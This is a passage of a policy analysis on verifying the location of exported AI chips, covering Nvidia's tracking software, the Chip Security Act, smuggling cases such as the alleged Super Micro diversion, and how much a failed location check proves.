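A shell company set up for one purchase can enrol, take delivery, remove the agent and close down. Nvidia can refuse to sell to it again, but that won't deter a company that doesn't plan to buy again. A state that doesn't mind discovery can also remove the agent, since its chips will run without it. Jacobs judged the optional version unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to take part. The new requirement formally removes that choice for neoclouds, but it doesn't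 stop them from entering a false location.

Bloomberg recently found servers with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the customer had enrolled the servers, the software's dashboard would probably have shown either that they were still in Malaysia or that they had stopped reporting, which would at least have given investigators a date.

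Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after shipment. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had studied every deployment by Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, and had "counted every one" of its GPUs. (Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.) But a count shows only what was in the building that day, and the men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly satisfied inspectors with dummy servers.

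Visits would be more useful if inspectors chose a random number on the spot and had the GPUs in every server sign it. The servers would have to be cut off from outside networks so that a distant GPU could not sign in their place. A dummy would fail this test immediately. The H100 and later GPUs can already produce such signatures, so the test would not have to wait for new hardware.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

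Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026. Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to agree to the plan, on 3 December.

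The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point. Negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort to remove a different chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's bill, but the Chip Security Act has now come through the stage when such changes are usually made.

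People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bill had changed very little, so the March version is the best available guide to what will become law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the changes are easy to follow:

| Provision | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
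|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms, if the study supports them | Commerce must require it | Commerce may require it, within 2 years of finishing the study |

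If the act became law at the end of December 2026, exporters might not need any mechanism until the end of 2027, and a requirement for stronger ones might not come until the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could move faster. O'Gara and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at about three years, so under that timeline many chips sold in 2027 could be near the end of their use when the stronger requirement came.

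The act also seems to do little about chips already abroad. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An honest company that resells its used GPUs would have to add a security mechanism, but a smuggler who moves them secretly would ignore the requirement.

### A ping, an audit or a company's word

The March text defines a security mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and its examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end-user's approved destination". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company attestations (statements by a company, not a chip's digital signature) and pings. The strictest option would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

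One of these methods is enough, and Commerce decides which. A law that its supporters describe as requiring location verification could therefore rely on a company's word, which location verification is supposed to replace. Even a ping proves little by itself, because the chip may report a position that its owner supplied, in which case the result is no better than a compute zone.

Rehman's main objection to the audits is that "periodic" audits need not be random, so the owner may have enough warning to prepare. Rehman worries that owners will remove incriminating objects before the inspectors arrive, as in nuclear inspections. An owner who has diverted chips has the opposite problem and must make the missing chips appear to be present, for instance by borrowing some or building dummies, both of which are harder at short notice.

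Nvidia could reasonably argue that Fleet Intelligence already meets the requirement. Eastland describes the measure as calling for a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and Fleet Intelligence monitors inventory. But the March text requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and a label that the owner typed in hardly seems reliable in that sense. Commerce will have to decide whether Fleet Intelligence qualifies, and its decision will probably affect tampering more than anything in the act itself.

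The text also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so it matters what chipmakers can do now. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this" but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

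Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account alone would not settle whether location checks are feasible. But an Nvidia official had already described a feature that estimates location from network delays, and the company had demonstrated it privately by December 2025. Nvidia would struggle to argue that such a check is infeasible. It could still argue that nobody has tested one against owners who cheat, which seems to be true. The act's requirements also cover other chipmakers' products, and those companies may be less prepared.

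### The duty to report tampering

The March text directs Commerce to write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a chip's security mechanism cannot rule out illegal diversion to a "destination of concern". No one would have to prove that the chip had moved, so a server that stopped answering or answered too slowly would be enough to trigger a report.

The rule must also cover evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, including "efforts to disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent chip security mechanisms". This wording would probably cover an owner who entered a false location without touching the hardware. Failed attempts also count, so an attack that left the chip's key intact would still be reportable.

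How much BIS learns will depend on which mechanism Commerce chooses. With annual audits, a chip that leaves at a random point in the year goes unnoticed for six months on average, until the next audit. With daily signed pings from landmarks, the first failed check would come within a day. With daily reports that carry the owner's own label, there might be no failed check until someone visited the site.

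Timed checks could create the opposite problem by flagging chips that have not moved. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, 5% of computers that reported their true location failed even with 450 landmarks. At that rate, the 100,000 GPUs on Fleet Intelligence would produce 5,000 false reports. Chips in one data centre share the same connections, so the failures would probably be concentrated at a few sites and be easier to investigate. The act also allows "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before a report is due. Commerce will have to set that time carefully, because a smuggler could use a month allowed for repairs to ship the chips and close the company.

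Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on competition with China describes the reporting duty as falling on chip manufacturers, who would have to share credible information about diversion. This is another limit, because a manufacturer can report only what it sees, and it would have nothing to report if its software showed a healthy server in Malaysia.

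BIS could compare the reports with its own records. However, the March text allows but does not require Commerce to keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks the register should be compulsory, which seems right. A report that a chip has gone silent is much more useful if an investigator can look up where the chip should be and whether the same buyer's other chips have gone silent too.

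### China's objection

TRT World reported in December 2025 that China's main cybersecurity regulator had asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. In its announcement that month, Nvidia said its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors" and presented the open-source agent as something customers could inspect themselves.

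A landmark check does not need a backdoor, because the landmark receives no information about the data on the chip. Fleet Intelligence collects much more. Its power and usage readings would show a US company how busy a data centre is and when it starts a large job. A foreign government could reasonably object to that, even if the agent can't change anything on the server. A regulator who wanted wide acceptance abroad would do better with a separate location check that sends only signed replies.

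The objection would be harder to answer if the United States went on to control whether chips can run. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Like the operating licences CNAS proposed, this would deal with owners who remove the agent. But it would also require Nvidia to build something close to a kill switch, which Nvidia told customers its GPUs did not have.

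## What traces would tampering leave, and who could see them?

The Chip Security Act would require reports of tampering, but a company can report only what someone has noticed. A tampering footprint is any observable trace of an attempt to defeat a location check, such as an odd timing, an opened server, an unusual purchase or something a lorry driver remembers. Nobody can see all of these. For example, a landmark operator can watch a chip's replies and a repair technician can see the server, but neither can see both.

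Nobody has publicly documented an owner faking a timing check on an AI chip, but hardly any AI chips face such a check, so the lack of cases is not very reassuring. Predictions about the traces timing fraud would leave therefore rest on reasoning and on experiments with other computers. By contrast, replica servers, false papers and missing hardware have all featured in real cases.

### A catalogue of traces

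"Telemetry" in the table means the readings a server sends about itself, such as power use and temperature.

| Trace | Tampering that could cause it | Who could see it | Innocent causes | How an adversary might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausibly wide region | Delaying every reply | Landmark operator | Poor routes, congestion, no landmark nearby | Add only a little delay, which helps only near a border |
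| Sudden change in usual round-trip times | Moving the chip, or starting to delay or relay its replies | Landmark operator with stored timings | New internet provider, cable fault, new network equipment | Delay replies from the first day, at the cost of a wider region |
| Network route that does not fit the claimed site | Using a relay or a private line | Landmark operator, internet providers | Indirect commercial routing | Make up routers inside a network the owner runs |
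| Silence | Unplugging the chip, blocking its replies or removing its software | Landmark operator, chipmaker | Repair, storage, network failure, sites kept offline | Offer a believable excuse |
| One identity answering from two places | Copying the chip's key | Registry operator who compares all replies | Clerical error, or a lawful move between checks | Keep one of the two machines silent |
| Telemetry that does not fit the declared workload | Inventing readings, or leaving an idle stand-in | Chipmaker, cloud customers, electricity supplier | Spare capacity, a cancelled project | Report readings that look normal |
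| Opened or missing hardware | Extracting a key, or selling the chip | Inspectors, repair technicians | Repairs and upgrades | Replicas, moved labels, false fault reports |
| Purchases of fibre or specialised tools | Building a faster route, or attacking the chip | Network companies, toolmakers, banks | Ordinary business and research | Buy through a front company |
| People who know | Any scheme that needs helpers | Colleagues, hauliers, brokers, rivals | Mistakes and grudges | Involve few people, preferably beyond the reach of US law |

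### What landmarks can see over time

A landmark that stores its past measurements can provide a baseline for each chip. IAPS suggests treating a sudden rise or fall in a chip's usual round-trip time as a sign that the chip may have moved, but concedes that new connections at the data centre could cause the same change.

Comparing neighbouring chips helps to distinguish a move from a network problem. Suppose a company declares 1,000 chips at one site in Singapore, and replies from ten of them start reaching a landmark in the city 3 ms later than before. A new internet provider or a damaged cable would probably have slowed all 1,000. Moving the ten to Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away, would add at least 3 ms over glass fibre. They might instead be behind a faulty switch, but a regulator would know which ten to ask about. The comparison doesn't work if the owner moves all the chips at once.

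A fall in reply times also deserves attention, because replies get faster if an owner leases a private line or stops adding delay. They also get faster when an honest company buys a better connection.

IAPS also counts an impossible position, such as the middle of the Pacific, as a sign of manipulation. This applies to methods that report a single point. The centre of a large measured area can fall in the sea even when the owner is honest.

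Replies signed with the same key from two distant places are harder to explain innocently. If a landmark in Tokyo measures a round trip of 2 ms, the machine that replied is within 200 km of it. If a landmark in Singapore, about 5,300 km away, gets a 2 ms reply signed with the same key a minute later, then either two machines have the key or one of the landmarks is wrong.

However, anyone checking would notice that a key is in use in two places only if both machines respond. A smuggler can leave a computer with the stolen key in Tokyo and prevent the real chip in Shanghai from contacting any landmark. The new user might still reveal the chip's location by registering it for a warranty or technical support, if the company providing the support shares its records.

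### What a chip registry adds

Somebody has to compare records from different landmarks and companies to spot the same chip identity in two places. A chip registry could make these comparisons routine. IAPS compares it to the registers mobile networks use. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone that its owner has reported stolen. An AI chip doesn't need a network's permission to run, so a registry could help expose a diverted chip but not disable it.

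IAPS expects a registry combined with location checks to make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state adversaries. Nobody has tested this, but the reasoning is plausible. Besides faking a distance, an owner would have to register each chip with a believable site and history that agree with the records of every other chip there. For example, 5,000 B200 chips running at 1,200 watts each would draw 6 megawatts, before counting cooling. A company that registered them at an ordinary office address would have to explain where the power came from.

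An inspector can use the same logic without a list of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a violation is likely if a building does not, or could not, hold roughly the number of chips that should be there.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS can tell from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received in total, but not how many it still has. Data centres with Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventories. A full registry would also need updates whenever someone re-exported a chip from a third country, and some foreign governments and companies may not cooperate.

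Serial numbers can be unreliable because someone can move a label from one chip to another. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them for a quick screening, then confirming a powered-on chip's identity with a signature from the chip.

### Repairs, idle chips and purchases

An opened server or a missing chip is suspicious only if it is unusual. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an owner of 5,000 chips would replace 22 or 23 a year. An owner who reported 500 dead chips would stand out, but one who reported 30 probably wouldn't, and could have sold several of those 30.

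Low use is weak evidence that a chip is a stand-in. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that the security firm Lava looked at more than 12,000 GPUs whose monitoring pages were open to the internet, and nearly 60% showed no activity at that moment. Lava cautions that this snapshot does not represent the whole industry. Even so, a regulator who treated every idle chip as a stand-in would investigate many honest companies. A mismatch between separate records would be stronger evidence, such as telemetry that shows a full load when the electricity meter shows much less.

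Sellers can see specialised purchases but may have no reason to find them odd. Many companies lease private optical lines, and chip factories use focused ion beams to find faults. It would be more unusual for a small Malaysian cloud company to lease a line to a city where it had no declared site. But the network company might not know which sites the cloud company had declared, and the regulator might not know about the lease. The equipment for the attacks on server memory cost less than $1,000, so buying it would attract little attention.

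Payments for the chips are harder to hide. A Houston-area man pleaded guilty to smuggling after prosecutors accused him of trying to send $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs to China and Hong Kong, in what a US attorney called the first conviction for AI chip diversion. The attorney said the man's company had "virtually no assets" but received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The shipping papers described the goods as adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers. A bank could see the transfers and a customs officer could see the shipping papers, but neither necessarily saw both.

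Investigators outside government can also combine such records. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips into China by examining university purchases, South-East Asian trade routes and the ownership of an importer that handled $4.6 billion worth of chips.

### Why large schemes are harder to hide

With a handful of chips, a smuggler can check every detail. With thousands, someone may put a label on the wrong server, leave an old invoice in a box or forget to disconnect a chip. Suppose that each chip has a 0.1% chance of producing a slip that an outsider could see, and that a slip on one chip makes a slip on another no more or less likely. For 5,000 chips:

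chance of no slips = 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

chance of at least one slip = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If smugglers have a 0.1% chance of slipping up on each chip, independently of the others, the chance of at least one slip is 1% for ten chips and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often smugglers slip up.

An outsider also has to notice. If outsiders noticed only one visible slip in ten, the chance of discovery with 5,000 chips would fall to about 39%:

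1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The assumption of independence matters even more. It is fairly reasonable for physical work, because each label or seal is a new chance to slip, but much less reasonable for software. An owner who has found a way to fake replies will probably use it on every chip, and if it works on one it will probably work on all of them. The next table keeps the average risk at 0.1% per chip and changes only how the slips are related.

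| How slips are related | Chance of at least one slip among 5,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Every chip is independent | 99.3% |
| The chips are in 50 groups of 100, and a slip affects a whole group | 4.9% |
| One method covers all the chips, and a slip affects all of them | 0.1% |

The average number of exposed chips is five in every row. But if all the chips were tampered with by the same method, an investigator would usually see nothing and very occasionally see all 5,000 chips at once.

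Smugglers also differ in skill. Suppose nine in ten never make a mistake and the tenth makes one on 1% of chips. The average mistake rate is still 0.1% per chip, but a randomly chosen smuggler with 5,000 chips has only about a 10% chance of making any mistake. The 99.3% figure therefore holds only if all smugglers are similarly careless and their mistakes occur independently from chip to chip.

Tampering with many chips in the same way can leave a trace across them. If an owner declares chips at five sites but sends all their replies through one relay, the replies will slow down together when the relay is busy and stop together when it fails. Each chip might look normal by itself, but a regulator with a registry could notice that chips at sites declared as separate keep having the same problems at the same time.

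Estimates of total smuggling suggest that much of it goes unseen, though the hidden share is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's median estimate of the total was 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, more than half of the smuggled computing power had left no evidence in public sources, but at the bottom of the range almost all of it had left some.

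### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

The Super Micro case shows how inspectors can be fooled without anyone touching a chip's key or its timing. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men associated with the server maker with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports. The charges against the other two remain allegations. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

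According to the indictment, the men ordered the servers through a company in South-East Asia, whose executives helped them give the manufacturer false documents. A logistics company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports allegations that the men set up non-working replicas in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's auditors, and that Sun gave photos and videos of the replicas to an auditor who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense.

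The Commerce Department did its own check in December 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that, before the check, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas into the manufacturer's boxes. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the indictment, write that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

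Prosecutors say that surveillance cameras recorded people moving the labels. This fits the idea that people who physically work on each server risk being seen. But press accounts of the charges don't explain what first made investigators suspicious, so the recording may have confirmed an existing suspicion.

The missing servers seem to have stayed hidden for a long time. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the December inspection. The final users are also in dispute. Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

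A location check would probably have received no reply, because a replica has no key to sign with. That might not have alarmed anyone, since the servers were supposedly in storage, and genuine servers in storage wouldn't have replied either. A registry with a deadline for each chip's first reply would have made the storage excuse harder to sustain. Companies don't usually leave scarce and expensive chips in boxes for long, so a warehouse full of servers that had never been switched on should have prompted an inspection.

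Inspectors also have to do more than count boxes. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that they test whether the equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check visitors' credentials against a list sent in advance. Checking credentials takes almost no effort and might have exposed the impersonator.

Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said on 13 November that it was investigating possible false declarations involving server purchases and that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro said it had been responsive.

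### Smugglers who search for trackers

Landmarks can't track a server while it is boxed, so US officials have sometimes hidden location trackers in shipments they thought likely to be diverted to China. Reuters revealed the practice in August 2025, and Maritime Professional republished the report as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). The trackers are usually in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

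Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in a US case against two Chinese nationals quotes a message telling one of them to check servers with Nvidia H200 chips for a tracker: "you must look for it carefully". The defendants had been charged but not convicted when Reuters reported this.

The search left a written record that prosecutors could use, although they may have learned nothing from the tracker itself. Reuters could not establish how often officials used trackers in chip cases or when they began, and its sources in the supply chain didn't know who put the trackers in. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025).

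Investigators still have the locations a tracker sent before it was removed. If the tracker is left at a warehouse while the servers travel on, investigators know about the warehouse. That could be enough to find a witness or a camera recording, though it doesn't show where the servers went next. One of Reuters' sources said that a judge's warrant for the tracker makes the information easier to use as evidence in a criminal case.

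### Chips that buyers left in view

Sometimes nobody appears to have tried hard to hide the chips. In October 2026 Lava, based in Israel, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. US export controls bar sales of the B300 to China. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* first reported the link to China Telecom.

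Operators use a free Nvidia tool called DCGM Exporter to collect readings from their GPUs, including each chip's exact model and unique identifier. Many operators had left the tool open to the internet without a password, so anyone who found the right address could see the readings. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 2,000 exposed servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, in four scans between March and May 2026.

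A careless setting exposed the 32 chips, and their operator could have hidden them by restricting access. Lava now urges operators to restrict access because the tool also had a serious security flaw. If they do, this kind of trace will become rarer among both honest and dishonest owners.

The finding does not prove that the chips were in China. Lava itself warned that traffic could pass through an address in China while the hardware was elsewhere, and said it had not established any export violation. For example, a Chinese company might lawfully use chips in another country and route its traffic through China. The wider count of exposed GPUs in China is also uncertain. Help Net Security reported 1,967, while the later account in The Vanguard USA gives 4,724, and neither explains the difference.

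Nobody knew how the 32 chips had reached the network or who first bought them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If Nvidia or a server maker can match the identifiers to sales records, it could name the first buyer even if a later reseller forged the paperwork.

Nvidia did not deny the finding but called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", saying that recent court cases had found diversion of less than half of one per cent of controlled US products. Court cases cover only detected smuggling, and a small share of Nvidia's sales could still be a large share of China's computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total.

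A serial number helped identify another machine, this one in Shanghai. A company there had offered an NVL72 rack of Blackwell Ultra chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the lender's filings included its serial number. Bloomberg reporters entered the number into a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack is about the size of a very large fridge and can weigh more than 1,500 kg, so many people must have seen it on the way. But the filings did not show how it had reached Shanghai, and Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it.

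The borrower had a reason to identify the rack accurately, because it needed the lender to believe that the rack existed. Owners of diverted chips may have the same reason to identify them accurately when they insure, repair or resell them. Each of these dealings can leave a record with someone who has no part in the smuggling.

AI models may also carry traces of the chips they were trained on. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports a claim that a new fingerprinting technique can identify the GPUs used to train openly released models. If the technique works, it could show that a Chinese developer used banned Blackwell chips, but it would not by itself show where those chips were, because the developer might have rented them in another country.

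### People who talk

The alleged Super Micro scheme needed brokers, executives at the buying company and a logistics firm. Any of them could have talked, as could a warehouse worker who noticed that the servers didn't work. A smuggler can use one software method on thousands of chips, but usually still needs people to buy, move and install them.

People can also reveal things that can't be learned from timings and serial numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* says six unnamed sources alleged that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained several thousand Blackwell chips through a smuggling ring that used fake data centres as fronts. An owner who sets up a real but temporary data centre could satisfy an inspector and pass a timing check, then move the chips later, but the people who dismantled the site would know.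 The DeepSeek claim remains an allegation from sources the public can't question, and Nvidia called such reports far-fetched.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected from fines that their original information led to. It would require BIS to set up a secure website for reports and to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible one. The bill would also guarantee confidentiality and bar employers from retaliating. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The House version left committee in April but had not passed the House when NTD reported.

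For a $10 million fine, the reward would be between $1 million and $3 million, which could easily be more than a smuggler pays a driver or technician to keep quiet. Such rewards would also make large schemes riskier, because they tend to involve more people and could lead to larger fines.

However, the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine. An established cloud company will probably have the money, but an employee who reports a shell company may get nothing, since its owners can empty the accounts before BIS finishes investigating. The bill's protection against dismissal may also do little for a technician in Shenzhen, who would have to worry about the Chinese authorities as well as an employer. The scheme seems most likely to bring in reports from staff at exporters, distributors and data-centre companies outside China, who may see the chips before they disappear.

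## How much does a failed or suspicious check prove?

A trace of tampering is evidence of diversion only if diverted chips leave it more often than chips that are where they should be. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often, by dividing the probability of an observation if the chip was diverted by its probability if the chip was not. An observation with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, one with a ratio of 100 is strong evidence of diversion, and one with a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

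The probability that a flagged chip was diverted depends on both the ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all chips that were diverted. If diversion is rare enough, most flagged chips will not have been diverted, even if the test is good.

### 100,000 chips and two kinds of trace

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips and smugglers have diverted 2% of them. Of the diverted chips, 90% reply slowly, compared with 5% of the honest ones. A cloned identity, where the same chip seems to answer from two places at once, shows up for 20% of the diverted chips and 0.01% of the honest ones. These rates are illustrative, though the 5% matches the share of honest computers that failed in the largest test by Sheng and colleagues.

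| | Slow reply | Cloned identity |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips flagged (of 2,000) | 1,800 | 400 |
| Honest chips flagged (of 98,000) | 4,900 | about 10 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90% ÷ 5% = 18 | 20% ÷ 0.01% = 2,000 |
| Share of flagged chips that were diverted | 27% | 98% |
| Share of unflagged chips that were diverted | 0.2% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the odds of diversion by the likelihood ratio gives the same answers. Before any check, the odds are 2,000 to 98,000, or 1 to 49.

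slow reply: 1/49 × 18 = 18/49, so 18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

cloned identity: 1/49 × 2,000 = 2,000/49, so 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 49) ≈ 98%

The figure is only 27% because there are 49 honest chips for every diverted one. Even though the test flags just 5% of honest chips, it flags almost three of them for every diverted chip it catches. A prosecutor who argued that a slow chip was 95% certain to be diverted, because only 5% of honest chips are slow, would be badly wrong, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

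A slow reply is still a good reason to look closer, since investigating only the slow chips cuts the number from 100,000 to 6,700. Avellar and Grunewald propose using timing as a first check that triggers a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. The timing test is much better at clearing chips than at identifying diverted ones. A chip that replies quickly has only a 0.2% chance of having been diverted, unless its owner is one of the few who can make another machine answer for it.

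### Why costly traces are strong evidence

A cloned identity is strong evidence of tampering because honest owners have no reason to copy a GPU's key, so almost none of them leave this trace. Extracting the key probably takes a laboratory, but the difficulty of the attack is not part of the calculation.

Dark fibre is also expensive, but many honest data centres lease it. If 30% of owners with diverted chips had a dark fibre line and 20% of honest owners did, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5. Finding such a line would raise the probability of diversion from 2% to 3%.

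Some traces are damning even though they cost almost nothing to produce. The accused in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to put a real server's serial number on a dummy.

A trace that is expensive to produce tends to have fewer innocent explanations, because people rarely do expensive things by accident. Security researchers are one exception. Some extract keys as part of their job, so a cloned identity that turns up at a university laboratory would be weaker evidence.

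The absence of a trace that is hard to produce, such as a cloned identity, proves little. In the example, a chip with no cloned identity still has a 1.6% chance of having been diverted, compared with 2% before the check, because most smugglers never copy a key. Careful adversaries will also avoid any trace they know the regulator looks for. If this reduced the share of diverted chips showing a cloned identity from 20% to 2%, a flagged chip would still be about 80% likely to have been diverted. But an unflagged chip would have a 1.96% chance, so a clean result would be almost worthless as evidence.

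### What silence means

A chip's failure to reply is weak evidence of tampering when replying is optional. Nvidia's opt-in Fleet Intelligence service covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while the company told Tom's Hardware that "tens of millions" are in service in approved countries. At most about 1% of those GPUs are enrolled, so Nvidia learns almost nothing when a randomly chosen one doesn't reply.

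Suppose that in a given month 60% of diverted chips send no reply, and 30% of chips with honest owners also send none because they are in storage, under repair, offline for security or not enrolled. The likelihood ratio is 2, and a silent chip has a 4% chance of being diverted. Then suppose the law requires a reply by a deadline. Honest owners fix their connections or explain the problem, and only 1% of their chips stay silent without an accepted reason. If the smugglers behave as before, the ratio rises to 60 and the chance of diversion to 55%.

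A duty to report makes a missed report more informative because honest owners will try not to miss one, but only if the duty is enforced. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for neoclouds that don't use its software, so an honest company has little reason to treat a missed report as urgent. Accepted excuses also weaken the evidence. If "awaiting repair" excuses a chip indefinitely, smugglers will claim that the chips they have smuggled are broken.

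Refusing an inspection is more deliberate than failing to respond to a location check. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. He also said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. A supplier can reasonably stop selling after blocked inspections, because it is deciding whether to take a further risk and does not have to establish what happened to earlier shipments.

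BIS does something similar with its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, BIS would begin listing a company if the host government had prevented a check for 60 days, and could move it towards the stricter Entity List after another 60. The company might have been willing to allow the check, so this policy puts pressure on governments but can also harm honest businesses.

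### When a whole data centre fails together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given the chip's true location. Two independent slow-reply flags would have a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324 and raise the probability of diversion to 87%. But if the landmark sends both challenges over the same poor route, the second flag adds little evidence. Suppose an honest chip that has failed once fails again 80% of the time, and a diverted chip 95% of the time. The second flag then has a ratio of only about 1.2, and the probability rises from 27% to 30%.

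The mistake gets much worse with many chips. If 1,000 chips in one building all reply slowly, one damaged cable could explain all of them, but a careless analyst could treat them as 1,000 independent warnings and conclude that diversion is certain. In such cases it makes more sense to count sites than chips. If the 100,000 chips sit in 100 data centres of 1,000 each, and two of these have moved to China, the regulator would expect about seven slow sites, including about two that were really diverted, and could visit all seven.

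A regulator learns more from a different kind of evidence than from repeating the same test. If a damaged cable caused the failed check, a test using a landmark on another company's network would avoid that cable, and an electricity bill doesn't depend on the internet.

### Mistaken and planted evidence

The 98% figure for cloned identities depends on only 0.01% of honest chips triggering the flag for any reason, including clerical errors, faulty landmarks and bugs in the registry. If such mistakes affected 0.1% of honest chips, the regulator would flag 98 of them instead of ten, and the share of flagged chips that were diverted would fall to 80%. If they affected 1%, the share would be 29%, hardly higher than for a slow reply. The flag cannot be more reliable than the records behind it, however hard a key is to copy. Before accusing anyone, the regulator should repeat the test with a new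 challenge, preferably from another landmark.

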